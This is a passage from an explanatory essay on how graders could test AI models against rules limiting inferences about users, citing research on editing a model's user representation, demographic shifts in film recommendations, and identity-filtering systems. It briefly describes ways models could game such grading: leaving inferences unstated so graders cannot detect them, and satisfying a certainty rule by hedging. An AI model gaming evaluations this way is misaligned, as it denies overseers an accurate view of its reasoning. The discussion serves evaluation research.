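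Training on the no-inference rule would reward a model for leaving its inferences unstated, and nobody could tell from the outputs whether it had made any. Researchers are getting better at examining what happens inside models. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's representation of its user into 128 numbers, then edited those numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this changed the model's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the ordinary activations.

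This doesn't yet give graders what they need. The researchers found out what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions, which raises the same doubt as the unfinished sentences in the earlier probe studies. They also found that easy training examples are misleading. Probes trained on users who stated their attributes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar users but only 0.43 on natural conversations.

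Their results also suggest that a model that draws no conclusions about its user might be less safe. Changing the model's conclusion about the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. Intent isn't a sensitive attribute, so the no-inference rule doesn't forbid conclusions about it. But the model may not fully separate intent from sensitive attributes. When the researchers edited one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average. Training a model not to draw one kind of conclusion could therefore disrupt others.

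The need rule is easier to test, because graders can compare answers. Yan and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about race, gender or age, and ended each with a request for five film recommendations. They ran 50 pairs for each type of user on five open models. Hints that the user was a child or was Black shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white didn't significantly shift any model's recommendations.

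A test like this shows that the answer changed but not whether it should have. Recommending children's films to a child may be what the request needs, while recommending films by race is much harder to defend. Yan and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore demographics, and this sometimes increased stereotyping. So pasting the need rule into a system prompt may not be enough.

Some differences are too small to see in a single pair of answers. Zhong and colleagues had to average over many prompts to detect that, when the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. In their main tests on two Claude models, the available reasoning mentioned who the user was in 118 of 14,066 trials. A 1.4-point shift hardly matters for one film list, but it could matter to a lender that handles a million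 applications.

A grader applying the need rule also has to decide what the request needs. Huang and colleagues had three language models judge whether each of 66 constraints in users' memories was necessary for each of ten tasks. All three models agreed on 94.5% of the 660 pairs, and the researchers checked the other 36 by hand. Need is therefore fairly easy to grade for routine errands. But the researchers counted only constraints that a memory stated explicitly, so a user's need for a refrigerator wouldn't have counted if nobody had written it down. They also scored whether each reply completed the task, because an assistant could avoid leaks by writing nothing. Training on the need rule would require scoring both leaks and task completion.

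Another way to apply the need rule is to filter what the model sees. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes identity cues the question doesn't depend on, gets an answer, and then adapts only its style to the user. This could work well for factual questions, but in the distress case, a filter that treated health cues as irrelevant might delete the only sign that the user was in danger.

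The other rules are harder to grade or easier to evade. Graders can count needless questions, but they can't tell an innocent quiz from one designed to reveal religion. A model can satisfy the certainty rule by hedging. Under the double-effect rule, a grader can check whether a less revealing message would have worked as well, but can't see whether the model relied on a conclusion. The company deciding whether the benefit justifies the exposure may also profit from that exposure.

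The need rule also has a loophole. An app could begin every conversation with a ready-made message from the user asking the assistant to "personalise everything to my background and beliefs". Almost any inference would then seem necessary to fulfil the user's request. A grader could ignore that message and ask whether the particular task, such as finding a parcel, would go worse without the inference.

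Graders also can't tell from replies what a company stores, so they would need the company's own records. The Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* gives one example of what to ask for. A business that relies on the state's 24-hour exception has to describe the inferences and their deletion schedule in its privacy notice, and explain in a separate assessment how it verifies that the inferences have been deleted.
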